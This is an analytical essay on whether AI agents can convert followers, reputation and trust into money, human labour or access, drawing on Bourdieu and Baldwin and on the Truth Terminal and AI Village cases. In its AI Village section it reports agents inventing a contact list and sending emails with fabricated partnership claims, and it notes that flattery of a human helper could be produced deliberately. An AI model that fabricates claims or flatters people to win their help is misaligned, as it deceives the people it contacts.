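# Reputation, audience and trust as a power resource for AI agents

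## What does it mean to call reputation, audience and trust a resource?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works on a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment wallet. Many agents appear in public as a persona, a named character whose manner of speaking comes from the model's training, instructions and memory. Some personas post on social networks and gather followers. Other agents sell services and collect ratings, or advise people on their work and health. In each case people listen to the agent, think well of it or rely on it, and that standing may be worth something. An early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot persona on the social network X, whose posts helped drive up the price of a cryptocurrency in 2024.

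In political science, a "power resource" is anything an actor can use to influence what others do. Money is an obvious example, as is computing power for AI systems. Whether an agent's reputation, its audience and the trust others place in it also count depends on what the agent can get with them, how reliably it can do so, and whether the agent or someone else benefits.

### Reputation, audience and trust

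Reputation is what others believe about an agent based on its past conduct. An audience is the people or other agents who regularly receive what a persona publishes. Trust is the willingness to rely on an agent when doing so exposes one to harm from it.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a loop in which reputation and trust affect each other. Customers and rating platforms judge what an agent does, and their judgements add up to a reputation. That reputation affects how believable the agent seems to strangers. Those who find it believable become willing to trust it with tasks, and how it handles them affects its reputation in turn. Audience is the number of people an agent can reach, whatever they think of it, so it is not part of this loop.

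The three often occur together, but an agent can have any one of them alone:

- A program that has won a poker tournament for bots has a reputation for playing well, even if it publishes nothing and nobody would let it near a bank account.
- A new character that a platform inserts into a million people's daily feeds has an audience in its first week, before it has any record and before anyone relies on it.
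- An assistant that arrives installed on an office computer may receive confidential files on its first morning. The employee trusts it because the employer chose it. It has no followers, and the employee knows nothing of its past.

An agent's reputation, audience and trust make up its social capital, a stock that it can build, spend or lose. Conversion means exchanging that stock for something else, such as money, human work, access or votes.

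Reputation is the easiest of the three to model. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes it by its level *F*, meaning how favourable the evaluations are, and its maturity *M*, meaning how much evidence supports them. A function *v*(*F*, *M*) gives the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent, and it never falls when *F* or *M* rises. A perfect score from three thousand customers can therefore attract more business than the same score from three. On this view, a reputation is valuable only for the future business it attracts.

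### Bourdieu: conversion costs labour

The best-known account of standing as a form of capital is the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's 1986 essay *Forms of Capital*. Bourdieu defines capital as accumulated labour. It takes time to build up, then tends to persist and yield profits. Social life therefore differs from roulette, where each spin is independent of the last.

Bourdieu distinguishes three forms of capital, whereas economists recognise one. Economic capital converts into money immediately and directly, while cultural and social capital do so only under certain conditions. Cultural capital consists of knowledge, tastes and skills, cultural goods such as books and paintings, and academic qualifications that certify competence. Social capital consists of the resources a person can draw on through a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another.

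For Bourdieu, a person's social capital depends on how many connections they can actually mobilise and on how much capital of every kind those connections hold. By that measure, a hundred investors may be a more valuable audience than a million schoolchildren. Bourdieu's networks rest on mutual acquaintance, which a persona and its followers mostly lack, but he allows for lopsided cases, noting that people with a great name are known to more people than they know.

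Bourdieu compares the conversion of capital from one form into another to the conservation of energy, because a gain in one place means a loss somewhere else. The common measure is labour-time, which includes both the labour stored in the capital and the labour needed to convert it. Someone who wants to turn money into friendship cannot simply hand over cash. They have to choose a present, personalise it and show care, so that the gift does not look like a payment. They also have to start long before they need help, because connections help only those who have kept them up over time, apparently for the sake of the relationship. The delay is part of what turns a plain debt into gratitude. Since nobody signs a contract, the other side may never return the favour. Bourdieu calls this the risk of ingratitude, and holds that the risk of loss grows the better people disguise the economic side of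 an exchange.

AI agents complicate Bourdieu's account because they can write a personal message to each of a million followers for very little money. If attention creates obligation because it takes effort to give, an agent's attention should create less of it, at least once people realise how little effort was involved. If people respond to the attention itself, an agent could build up social capital much faster than any human. Bourdieu had no reason to separate these two possibilities, because human attention is always scarce.

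### Parsons and Baldwin: is standing like money?

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons looked for other things that work like money. In *The Concept of Influence* (1963), he defined influence as a generalised medium of persuasion. Listeners accept an influential speaker's word because of who the speaker is, without checking the particular facts, much as a shopkeeper accepts a banknote without asking what it is useful for. In Parsons's account, solidarity backs influence as gold once backed paper money, because people are readiest to believe someone they regard as one of their own.

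Parsons described four such media, which the sociologist John Scott lists in a 2020 post: money for inducing people, political power for coercing them, influence for persuading them, and value commitments for appealing to their moral commitments. The difference between power and influence matters for AI agents because an audience mostly gives them influence. In Mayhew's chapter *Influence* (1997), an official who will lose a job unless favours are forthcoming is an example of power, and a newspaper editorial that changes its readers' opinions is an example of influence.

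Banks create money by lending out their deposits, and Parsons also thought that people create influence in a similar way when they join associations and lend them their names. A respected scientist who signs an open letter gives it weight and still has a good name afterwards. The total amount of influence is therefore not fixed, and one party can gain influence without another losing it.

The political scientist David Baldwin replied to Parsons directly. Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), objected first that Parsons had mixed up a resource with a relation. Power is a relation in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Money is only one of the means by which A can bring that about, so the proper counterpart of political power is purchasing power. (Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, had already objected that power,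 unlike money, sets up a particular kind of relation between people, a hierarchical one.)

Baldwin's more damaging objection is that political value has no agreed unit of measurement. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. Money solves this problem because people have agreed to express all values in one unit. Without a common measure, nothing can circulate very far as a medium of exchange, so political dealing stays close to barter, where each side has to find a partner who wants exactly what it offers and can supply exactly what it needs. Baldwin analyses money's advantage as liquidity, which has three components: money buys a wider range of goods than other resources do, more sellers accept it, and purchases are faster.

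Baldwin notes, though, that a reputation for honesty can sometimes serve a buyer almost as well as cash. Eight years later, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin expected a reputation for making credible threats or promises to rank high among power resources for fungibility (usefulness for many purposes), along with money, time and information. But Baldwin judged that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money. Some even become liabilities in a different setting. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. An AI persona famous for obscene jokes would face a milder version of this problem if its operator offered it to a hospital.

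Parsons seems right that people can often use their standing without giving it up, and Baldwin also seems right that standing has no standard exchange value. These claims are compatible because they concern different properties of a resource, and an analysis of AI agents needs to check both properties.

### Four tests for any conversion

Suppose that an AI persona with 200,000 followers offers them a newsletter at $5 a month, and that one follower in a hundred subscribes.

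The rate of conversion is then $10,000 a month, or five cents per follower, but that figure holds only for newsletters. Following Baldwin, we have no reason to expect the same followers to yield votes or job offers in proportion, so each kind of conversion needs its own estimate. Rates also change. Bourdieu observes that the value of an academic qualification depends partly on its scarcity, and followers may similarly lose value if every company runs a popular persona.

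The delay includes both the time it takes to build an audience and the time it takes to use it. The persona may have needed two years to gather its followers and a single afternoon to sell to them. Someone who already has money avoids the two years, which is a large part of what liquidity means. An agent that has no standing yet cannot use it to get help by tomorrow.

A buyer gives up the dollar they spend, but someone who recommends a newsletter may keep their reputation intact, or improve it if the newsletter is good. Recommendations may also shrink the audience. If each sales offer drives away 2% of the remaining followers, half are gone after about 34 offers. Fraud is the extreme case. Gatta and colleagues treat it as a liquidation, in which the agent takes what customers have entrusted to it and gives up the future income its good name would have brought.

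Last, the proceeds may go to someone other than the party with the standing. Bourdieu saw this problem in human groups, which concentrate their social capital in a spokesman who can then misappropriate it. With an AI persona, the visible figure is more likely to be the one left unpaid. The $10,000 goes to whichever account the payment company has on file. If that account belongs to a human, the persona's fame adds to the AI's own power only to the extent that the AI can direct how that human spends the money.

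### The parts of an agent

Who receives the proceeds is hard to settle for AI agents because "the agent" is a bundle of things in several hands:

- The model weights are the trained numbers that make up one particular AI model. Many agents can run on the same weights at once.
- The instructions and persona files are texts that give the agent its name, manner, aims and limits.
- The memory is a store of notes and past conversations, which software feeds back to the model when they seem relevant.
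- The accounts include social media profiles, e-mail addresses, marketplace listings and payment wallets.
- The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and holds its accounts.
- The developer is the company that trains the model and decides which versions stay available.
- The platform is the service on which the agent has its account and its audience.

Hu and colleagues divide the technical parts more finely, adding the code that coordinates the agent's steps, its permissions to use tools, and whatever text is in the model's context at a given moment. They also distinguish the configuration, which produces the behaviour, from the container, such as a registered name or a wallet address, which accumulates the ratings. Their argument that reputation cannot work for agents with replaceable parts starts from the fact that an operator can change the configuration without changing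 the container. Shared models are another problem. Most of the agents in a 2025 index that they cite run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many agents with separate reputations use much the same model.

### What does the capital attach to?

For humans, the resource is usually attached to the person. Bourdieu describes knowledge and cultivation as bound to the body, so they decline and die with their bearer, and an employer who wants a scholar's learning has to hire the scholar. An academic title is somewhat more detachable, since its value is formally independent of whoever holds it. A persona's following is even more detachable, because an operator can transfer it in a minute by handing over the password. For AI agents, it therefore helps to split the question of what the resource is attached to into three.

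One question is which parts of an agent must stay the same for its past record to predict its future conduct. The weights, instructions and memory are the natural candidates because they all shape behaviour, and experiments can measure how much each one matters.

Followers may also be fond of a character, a particular model version or a company's brand, and they may be mistaken about which of these produces the qualities they like. Even if they are mistaken, their attachment determines whether they stay after a change.

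Control of the resource belongs to whoever can post from the account, move the money, edit the instructions, withdraw the model or suspend the profile. Several parties usually hold some of these powers, and the AI may hold a few itself if the operator has given it access. The AI's accuracy and its audience's affection have little effect on who has control.

The newsletter persona shows how the three answers can diverge. If its operator switches to a cheaper model but keeps the name, files and account, two years of posts become weak evidence about what the persona will write next. Yet readers may not notice the change and may remain just as fond of the persona, and the operator controls the same things as before. If the platform instead suspends the account, the record still predicts the agent's behaviour and readers still like the character, but neither the agent nor its operator can reach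 them there.

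## How readily do followers and credibility become money?

In 2024, Truth Terminal, the chatbot persona on X, went from having a few dozen followers to having a wallet worth a million dollars within months. Nearly all of this was gifts, mostly tokens that would have been hard to sell in bulk, and a human controlled the wallet.

### How Truth Terminal found an audience

In early 2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, began having two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, talk to each other endlessly. He published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the two copies made up a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web.

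Ayrey then tried to train an AI copy of himself on his conversations with Claude, according to Blake Dodge's (2025) profile in *Pirate Wires*. His coding error gave far too much weight to the moments when he had pushed Claude into refusing a request, and the resulting model wrote like an attention-seeking teenager from an old internet forum. Lazar (2024) identifies the underlying model as Llama 70b, whose weights anyone can download, in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*. Ayrey's own training data was small, perhaps 500 megabytes, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

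Sources differ on how the audience grew. Dodge reports that Ayrey opened the X account in July 2024 and that it had 8,000 followers within a week. The Information reports that the bot launched in the spring and had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed it. Both agree that Andreessen noticed it very early, so some of its followers may have come from his audience.

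The first money came from Andreessen too. In a public exchange, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000, which *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describes as a grant. According to a transcript from soon afterwards, the bot had 8,500 followers, so the gift was worth almost $6 per follower, but that average is misleading because one rich follower gave all of it. The case fits well with Bourdieu's point that the value of connections depends on what the connected people own.

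The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey influenced which ones appeared. Lazar says the bot was free to post what it liked, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In the CIP interview, Ayrey says he picked among alternative continuations of the model's text and generated more from the promising ones. He has also said that he had the account's login but did not write posts himself, and that he had deleted only two. These accounts are compatible if Ayrey acted as an editor, selecting from the large amount of text the model produced. The persona's following is therefore evidence of what a model and a human editor can achieve together, and we can't tell from this case how the model would have done alone.

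### The token

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency created around a joke, usually with no business behind it, so it is worth only what the next buyer will pay. In autumn 2024, Truth Terminal kept posting about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a memecoin, used the name to create a token, GOAT. Another X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it some GOAT. The bot replied with one and then began to promote the coin.

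GOAT's market value (its price multiplied by the number of tokens) passed $300 million within six days, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), and $500 million within ten, according to The Information. Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection with it.

It is unclear how much of GOAT's rise was due to Truth Terminal. In a *Daily Dot* article on whether the bot was about to become a crypto millionaire, Marlon Ettinger reports that the price jumped when it posted about the coin. But Lazar also points to swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them, and a widely shared post about an AI getting rich brought in more buyers. An earlier coin in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, never took off. Dodge writes that fans and scammers later made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour, and only a few became valuable. GOAT was a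 rare success, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much AI personas can earn.

### What was each follower worth?

Ettinger gives all the figures needed for a calculation on one date, around 16 October 2024. Truth Terminal had 63,400 followers, its wallet held just under $500,000, and GOAT's market value was a little over $250 million. So:

- The wallet held about $7.90 per follower.
- The wallet was worth about 0.2% of the token's market value.
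- The token's market value came to about $3,900 per follower.

The viral post that spread the story credited the AI with a crypto fortune of $150 million, which was the value of all GOAT tokens combined. The newsletter amistrongeryet examined the claim and put the GOAT in the bot's wallet at about $300,000, or 0.2% of that total. The proportion hardly changed because most of the wallet was a fixed batch of 1.93 million tokens out of one billion.

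Unlike the five cents a month in the newsletter example, the $7.90 came from token promoters rather than ordinary followers. The promoters paid in tokens that had cost them almost nothing. At the lowest price recorded on 10 October 2024, around GOAT's launch, 1.93 million tokens cost less than $40. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone can see what a wallet on a public blockchain contains, so a promoter who sends it tokens advertises the coin to everyone who looks, and benefits further if the bot mentions it.

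This is advertising income, but the advertiser pays in a currency they created, and its value depends on whether the advertisement works. This explains how a wallet could fill up so quickly and why so much of its contents had no real value.

The case also bears on whether an AI can make a million dollars, a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed. A sceptic whom Ettinger quotes objected that the bot had made no trading profits and had planned nothing, since people had simply sent it coins. That seems an accurate account of how the bot got the coins, but humans with large followings also receive free goods from people who want publicity, and we usually count those goods as part of what the following is worth.

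### From paper value to cash

Multiplying a wallet's tokens by their latest price assumes that the owner could sell all of them at that price. Even before any sale, the calculated value can vary greatly with the date, as it did for the original gift of 1.93 million GOAT. The prices below come from Arkham, Lazar, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* and Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | Paper value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source |
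|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 (low) | $0.0000195 | $38 | CoinMarketCap |
| 15 October 2024 | about $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| April 2026 | $0.01885 | $36,000 | CoinMarketCap |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.0138 | $27,000 | Delta |

Selling also pushes the price down. Many small tokens trade through an automated pool, in which software holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars and sets prices so that *x* times *y* stays constant. Before fees, someone who sells *n* tokens into the pool receives *y* × *n* / (*x* + *n*) dollars. The more they sell, the less they get for each token, and they can never take out more than the *y* dollars in the pool.

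CoinMarketCap's April 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of what GOAT holders could get by selling. GOAT's market value was $18.85 million, and its liquidity, the money and tokens available for trading, was 7.64% of that, or $1.44 million. If all of this were in one pool, half of it in dollars, the pool would hold about $720,000 and 38 million GOAT. The original gift, worth $36,000 on paper, would sell for about $35,000. Someone with 5% of all GOAT, worth $940,000 on paper, would get only about $410,000. All the holders together could take out at most $720,000, or 4% of the market value. GOAT also trades on exchanges that match buyers with sellers directly, so holders could get more than this, but a large sale would push the price down there too.

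In October 2024, when GOAT was trading heavily, Lazar thought Truth Terminal could probably have sold its GOAT and kept a good part of the value. Its other tokens were harder to sell. Fans had found an outline for a coin called SCOOP in the old Claude transcripts, created the coin, and sent the bot the large allocation the outline specified. The value of that holding fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million in one morning.

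Vasileva (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 the agent's wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, with a paper value of $43 million. More than $25 million of that was in one donated token, BORI. Vasileva says that selling the donated tokens would essentially have killed the projects behind them.

Ayrey did make one big sale, of 15 million units of Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by Truth Terminal's posts. They were worth almost $22 million at the market price of $1.45 on 23 January, although Vasileva gives no sale price. Ayrey sold them privately to avoid crashing the market, and the buyer had to hold them for the long term. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports Ayrey's condition that they be "held responsibly". A buyer who can't resell quickly would normally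 want a discount, so Ayrey probably received less than $22 million. Even so, this sale is the best evidence that a sizeable part of the fortune could become spendable money.

GOAT has since lost about 99% of its peak value. Delta put its market value at $13.77 million on 12 August 2026, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* gives a similar $14.1 million. Their figures for daily trading differ widely, at $118,000 and $1.29 million. CoinGecko also shows 28 times as much trading in perpetual futures, but these are bets on the price that don't require any GOAT to change hands, so they are little help to someone with a lot of GOAT to sell.

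The current value of Truth Terminal's whole treasury is much less clear, because the $43 million depended so heavily on BORI and other tokens with few buyers. In January 2025 it held about 0.5% of all GOAT and planned to keep it. If it still had those tokens in August 2026, they were worth about $69,000. The persona's follower count was a poor guide to its wealth. The account had grown to a quarter of a million followers by the time of Dodge's profile, which works out at 28 cents of GOAT per follower. In October 2024, when the audience was a quarter of the size, the wallet held $7.90 per follower.

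### Who collected the money?

Truth Terminal could write posts but could not trade or create tokens. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would pass it to a legal entity. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which Lazar points out was futile because it could act only through Ayrey. In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. He did this partly because he risked a large tax bill on paper gains. The foundation can legally hold the persona's money, but humans still have to sign for it.

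Ayrey also received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts in his own wallet. They were worth over $800,000 in late October 2024, and he said at the time that he had not traded them. The two wallets together held only about 0.3% of the supply, and traders and early buyers held the rest.

Fartcoin followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Fortune (2024) reports that a chatbot came up with the idea, an unidentified person launched the coin, and its value passed $1 billion. Its value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Truth Terminal's wallet received only what holders chose to donate.

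Donald Trump's memecoin shows how much more a famous name can earn when its owner sets the terms. Trump announced the coin to his followers on X and Truth Social in January 2025. According to financial disclosures described in Fortune (2026), he made $636 million from it. His affiliates own roughly 80% of the tokens, and he also earns a fee on every trade, so he profits even when the price falls. Truth Terminal held 0.19% of GOAT and got no such fee. With the same audience but an 80% share, its stake in October 2024 would have been worth $200 million on paper instead of half a million.

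GOAT might never have reached that price on Trump's terms. Blockworks counted its wide ownership in its favour, since the ten largest holders had only about 10% of the tokens and Ayrey and the bot had received theirs as gifts. Buyers had less reason to fear that the people behind the persona would suddenly sell. An operator who keeps most of a coin gets a larger share but gives buyers a reason to stay away. Still, the 400-fold gap between the two arrangements leaves plenty of room for something in between. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* notes that the bot had at first discussed launching its own token, and an operator who wanted to make money would presumably do that next time.

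Making money from the audience also made the account harder to run. Promoters constantly posted at the bot. It once promoted a token after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave, which suggests that its endorsements were not hard to get. A hacker who was using tokens to swindle other people also broke into Ayrey's accounts. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto promoters. He gave up some income to protect the persona, a choice that an operator interested only in money might not make.

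### Does it help to be credible, or to be an AI?

Buying a memecoin on a persona's recommendation takes very little trust in the persona. A buyer can doubt its honesty and its understanding of finance, as long as they expect that many other people have seen the same post and will buy after them. This makes memecoins an unusually easy way to turn fame into money, so Truth Terminal is weak evidence about whether credibility can be turned into money too. A customer who hires an agent to keep accounts has to trust that its work is good, and a quarter of a million followers who enjoy its jokes are little evidence of that.

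GOAT's buyers did seem to care that an AI wrote the posts. Just after the price reached $0.52 and made Truth Terminal a millionaire, somebody noticed a spelling mistake and concluded that a human was behind the account, and the price plunged. The Block reports double-digit falls in the tokens the bot had endorsed, and quotes the explanation that language models can reproduce typing errors because they imitate text. By 25 October, GOAT's price had been as high as $0.85.

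On this reading, buyers were paying partly for the AI label, and the token lost value because they suspected a human had written the posts. But memecoin prices swing sharply for many reasons, so one fall that coincided with a rumour is weak evidence. Buyers apparently accepted a human editor as long as the machine did the writing. Ayrey's role in choosing the posts was public, and Blockworks doubted that the average buyer minded it.

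AI personas were a novelty in 2024, but in music they no longer are. An operator can create a thousand AI singers in an afternoon without attracting any listeners. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Streaming services generally pay royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and have software play them. If the 85% rate still held, real people playing AI music would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

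AI-made songs have a small audience on Deezer, but it's unclear from Deezer's figures how much of this is because listeners avoid music they know an AI made. Deezer labels these songs but also keeps them out of its recommendations, so few people ever come across them.

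## Can an AI's standing obtain human work or access?

People who bought GOAT on Truth Terminal's recommendation hoped to sell it for more. Unpaid help is better evidence that people will give an AI agent something because they like it or believe in it, since volunteers don't expect to profit. An agent can also hire people, but workers need not have heard of it before, so hiring uses social capital only if the money it pays them came from an audience.

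### What viewers gave the AI Village

Much of the evidence on unpaid help comes from the AI Village, an experiment that the organisation Sage runs and reports on at its site AI Digest. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and access to a shared group chat. Staff set the group an open-ended goal every one to four weeks, and anyone can watch the agents live or read their logs. From April to December 2025, staff gave 16 goals to 19 models, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. Staff otherwise mostly don't intervene. AI Village describes one message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more in a week of 20 running hours. Until about July 2025, however, viewers could also write in the group chat, and they gave the agents a lot of help.

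The first goal was to raise as much money as possible for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, posted on Twitter, answered questions from the public and sent a press release. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the result at $8.27 per agent per hour and guesses that the agents cost more than they raised.

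In spring 2026 a newer group of agents tried again, this time for Doctors Without Borders, and raised $510. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports 17 donors, an average of $30 each. The newer agents were much more capable and built a 29-page campaign site, two videos and two games, but they raised only about a quarter as much as the first group. Tekofsky (2026) writes in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the main reason was that fewer people were excited to follow along. Followers had been the main source of donations the first time.

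If donors had been rewarding good campaign work, the second total should have been higher. They seem more likely to have been paying for the fun of watching something new, in which case the money came from the agents' audience rather than their reputation. But the two campaigns are hard to compare, because the second had a different charity and a chat closed to humans, and for weeks the agents thought the total they had to beat was $232. They also did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents. On one small blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

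One human viewer, using the name Minuteandone, did work for the campaign throughout. They reported broken links, suggested that the agents make a game, and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel when it had assumed it couldn't. They also objected that the site's automatic thank-you letters felt like lying because the letters were not personalised and did not come from the agents, which is much the same point Bourdieu made about gifts.

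The agents' other results in 2025 were on a similar scale:

- They sold about $200 of merchandise from their own online shops, and the winning agent made $126 profit.
- Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week, then only eight more by the time of Tekofsky's review. At the one-in-a-hundred rate in the earlier newsletter example, that is about one paying reader.
- They recruited 39 people for an experiment that needed 126, and then found that they had never built in the conditions they meant to compare.

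The chat had closed to humans partway through the shop contest, so by then the agents were doing nearly all the work themselves. But Tekofsky notes that their customers and readers were often people who already watched the Village. Sage had drawn that audience with an unusual show, and we don't know how many of them an unknown agent would have reached.

### Getting people to turn up

For their second goal, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents wrote the story, made the slides and sign-up form, and publicised the event. They spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Viewers reminded them that they had no budget and coached them through CAPTCHAs. After the agents had tried and failed for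 20 days to find a venue, staff told them to pick a park, and later provided someone to film the event.

The agents still needed a person to host the event. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a little over 400 Twitter followers by then, posted a request the day before, and a San Francisco resident named Larissa Schiavo volunteered. She brought her own laptop and satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the votes on how the plot should continue. This is one of the clearest cases we have of an AI's audience providing human labour.

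Schiavo's reasons for helping had little to do with the agents' record. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she says she was mostly curious. She had been working with Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but was not sure the models had any welfare to improve. She also wanted to set a precedent of people helping AI agents in good faith when little was at stake. She was also moved, more than she liked, when she discovered that the agents had listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE", which she describes as flattery that went straight to her ego. The flattery was probably unintentional, but an agent could easily produce it on purpose.

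Most of the audience were people Schiavo knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, although one person said they had flown in from Texas. So the agents' post recruited one person, and some of the crowd probably came because of her. Afterwards she warmed to Claude, which had answered her e-mails and helped fix the story. She offered to buy a cake for a second event and put up $100 for supplies, and Eleos offered $250. The agent's good conduct earned it standing with her mainly after she had agreed to help, and that standing then led to a further offer.

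A year later the Village held another event in San Francisco. More than 70 people said they would come and 15 did, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026). The agents were again more capable than their predecessors, and they had more human help. Staff had assigned Schiavo to the project from the start. She signed the venue's rental agreement, did the shopping and brought in two friends to help with the demonstrations. Her work in 2026 therefore says much less about the agents' own pull than her work in 2025 does. (Claude models write AI Digest's summaries of individual goals, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

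### Who says yes to an AI?

In February 2026 the agents had a week to get a park cleaned. Nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers, but 13 people signed up to clean parks in New York and San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*. One of them said they had liked an article by the agents on why parks get dirty. If the volunteers showed up at the same rate as the guests in June, only about three would have come.

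The most committed helper was a stranger who went by bearsharktopus-dev. She promoted the project on Tumblr, organised a group of four for the New York cleanup, and on her own initiative cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent back before-and-after photographs. She wrote on Tumblr that the project was what she had always wanted AI to be, a machine that people could still see as a friend. Affection motivated her to do work that would normally require payment. Other people have also worked unpaid for a model they liked, by spending their time protesting on its behalf.

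Cold requests did much worse. In October 2025 the agents e-mailed more than 50 charities about a tool for finding welfare benefits, and AI Digest reports that none replied. Tekofsky found that in this campaign and a later one for a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the game's popularity. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents also made up most of the addresses. We therefore can't infer much from the lack of replies about how charities would respond to an honest e-mail from an agent with a real record. The invented claims do suggest that the agents saw that a good reputation would be useful.

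An AI fundraiser for established institutions has raised far more. Its maker, Givzey, says the video avatar brought in $2 million for 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?*. That averages $40,000 per institution. The avatar is openly an AI, but it writes to donors on behalf of places like the College of William & Mary, which many of them presumably already supported. Donors only had to be willing to deal with the avatar, not believe in it, and some would have given anyway. The average institution raised 20 times as much as the Village's first fundraiser, which is a rough sign of how much more an institution's good name is worth than a novel AI's.

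### Hiring people on RentAHuman

An agent with money can, at least in principle, hire people without first building a reputation. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks such as making deliveries and taking photographs. Workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when a job is done, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can search for workers and book them through software, without anyone clicking on a web page.

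Far more people have signed up for work on the platform than it has places for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform counted more than 776,000 sign-ups by July 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, when the platform claimed 539,000 workers. Those listings had places for 12,049 people, or about one for every 45 workers. Many of the places were in bulk jobs, such as following a social media account for a dollar. The median pay across all listings was $25 per worker.

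Few listings show evidence that anyone finished the job. Of the 303 listings, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker. A requester can apparently mark a listing complete without having hired anyone. One of the researchers tried a small job, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who did no better in two days. These two accounts come from the site's first weeks, and new marketplaces often have few customers.

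By 31 May there were more listings. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that requesters had cancelled 531 of them. After removing promotional posts and posts by people advertising their own services, he had 779 real tasks. These are advertisements, so they don't show how many people did the work or got paid. RentAHuman says on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator that it now runs "live deployments", including data collection for AI and robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages. If this is true, some paid work is getting done, but the page doesn't give the number of jobs or workers.

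It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. In February, a third of the listings had arrived through channels meant for software, but the platform labelled nearly every listing "human", including all of those. A person can use the software channels and an agent can use the website, so neither figure gives the real share.

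Paid work still requires some trust. A worker who crosses town to photograph a shop has to believe that the payment will come. RentAHuman offers escrow, in which the platform holds the money until the task is complete, so the worker can rely on the platform instead of an unknown agent. An unknown agent can then hire as easily as a famous one, unless the escrow fails, in which case a reputation for paying promptly becomes valuable.

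### Accounts and permissions

Access means being allowed to do something that others can refuse, such as posting in a forum, opening an account or changing a file. Reddit ties access to reputation unusually directly. Users gain points, called karma, when others approve of their comments, and some communities let only users with enough karma start a discussion. In the AI Village's first fundraiser, OpenAI's o1 set out to collect karma so that it could start discussions in these communities. Before it had enough, Reddit suspended it for being a bot, regardless of the quality of its comments.

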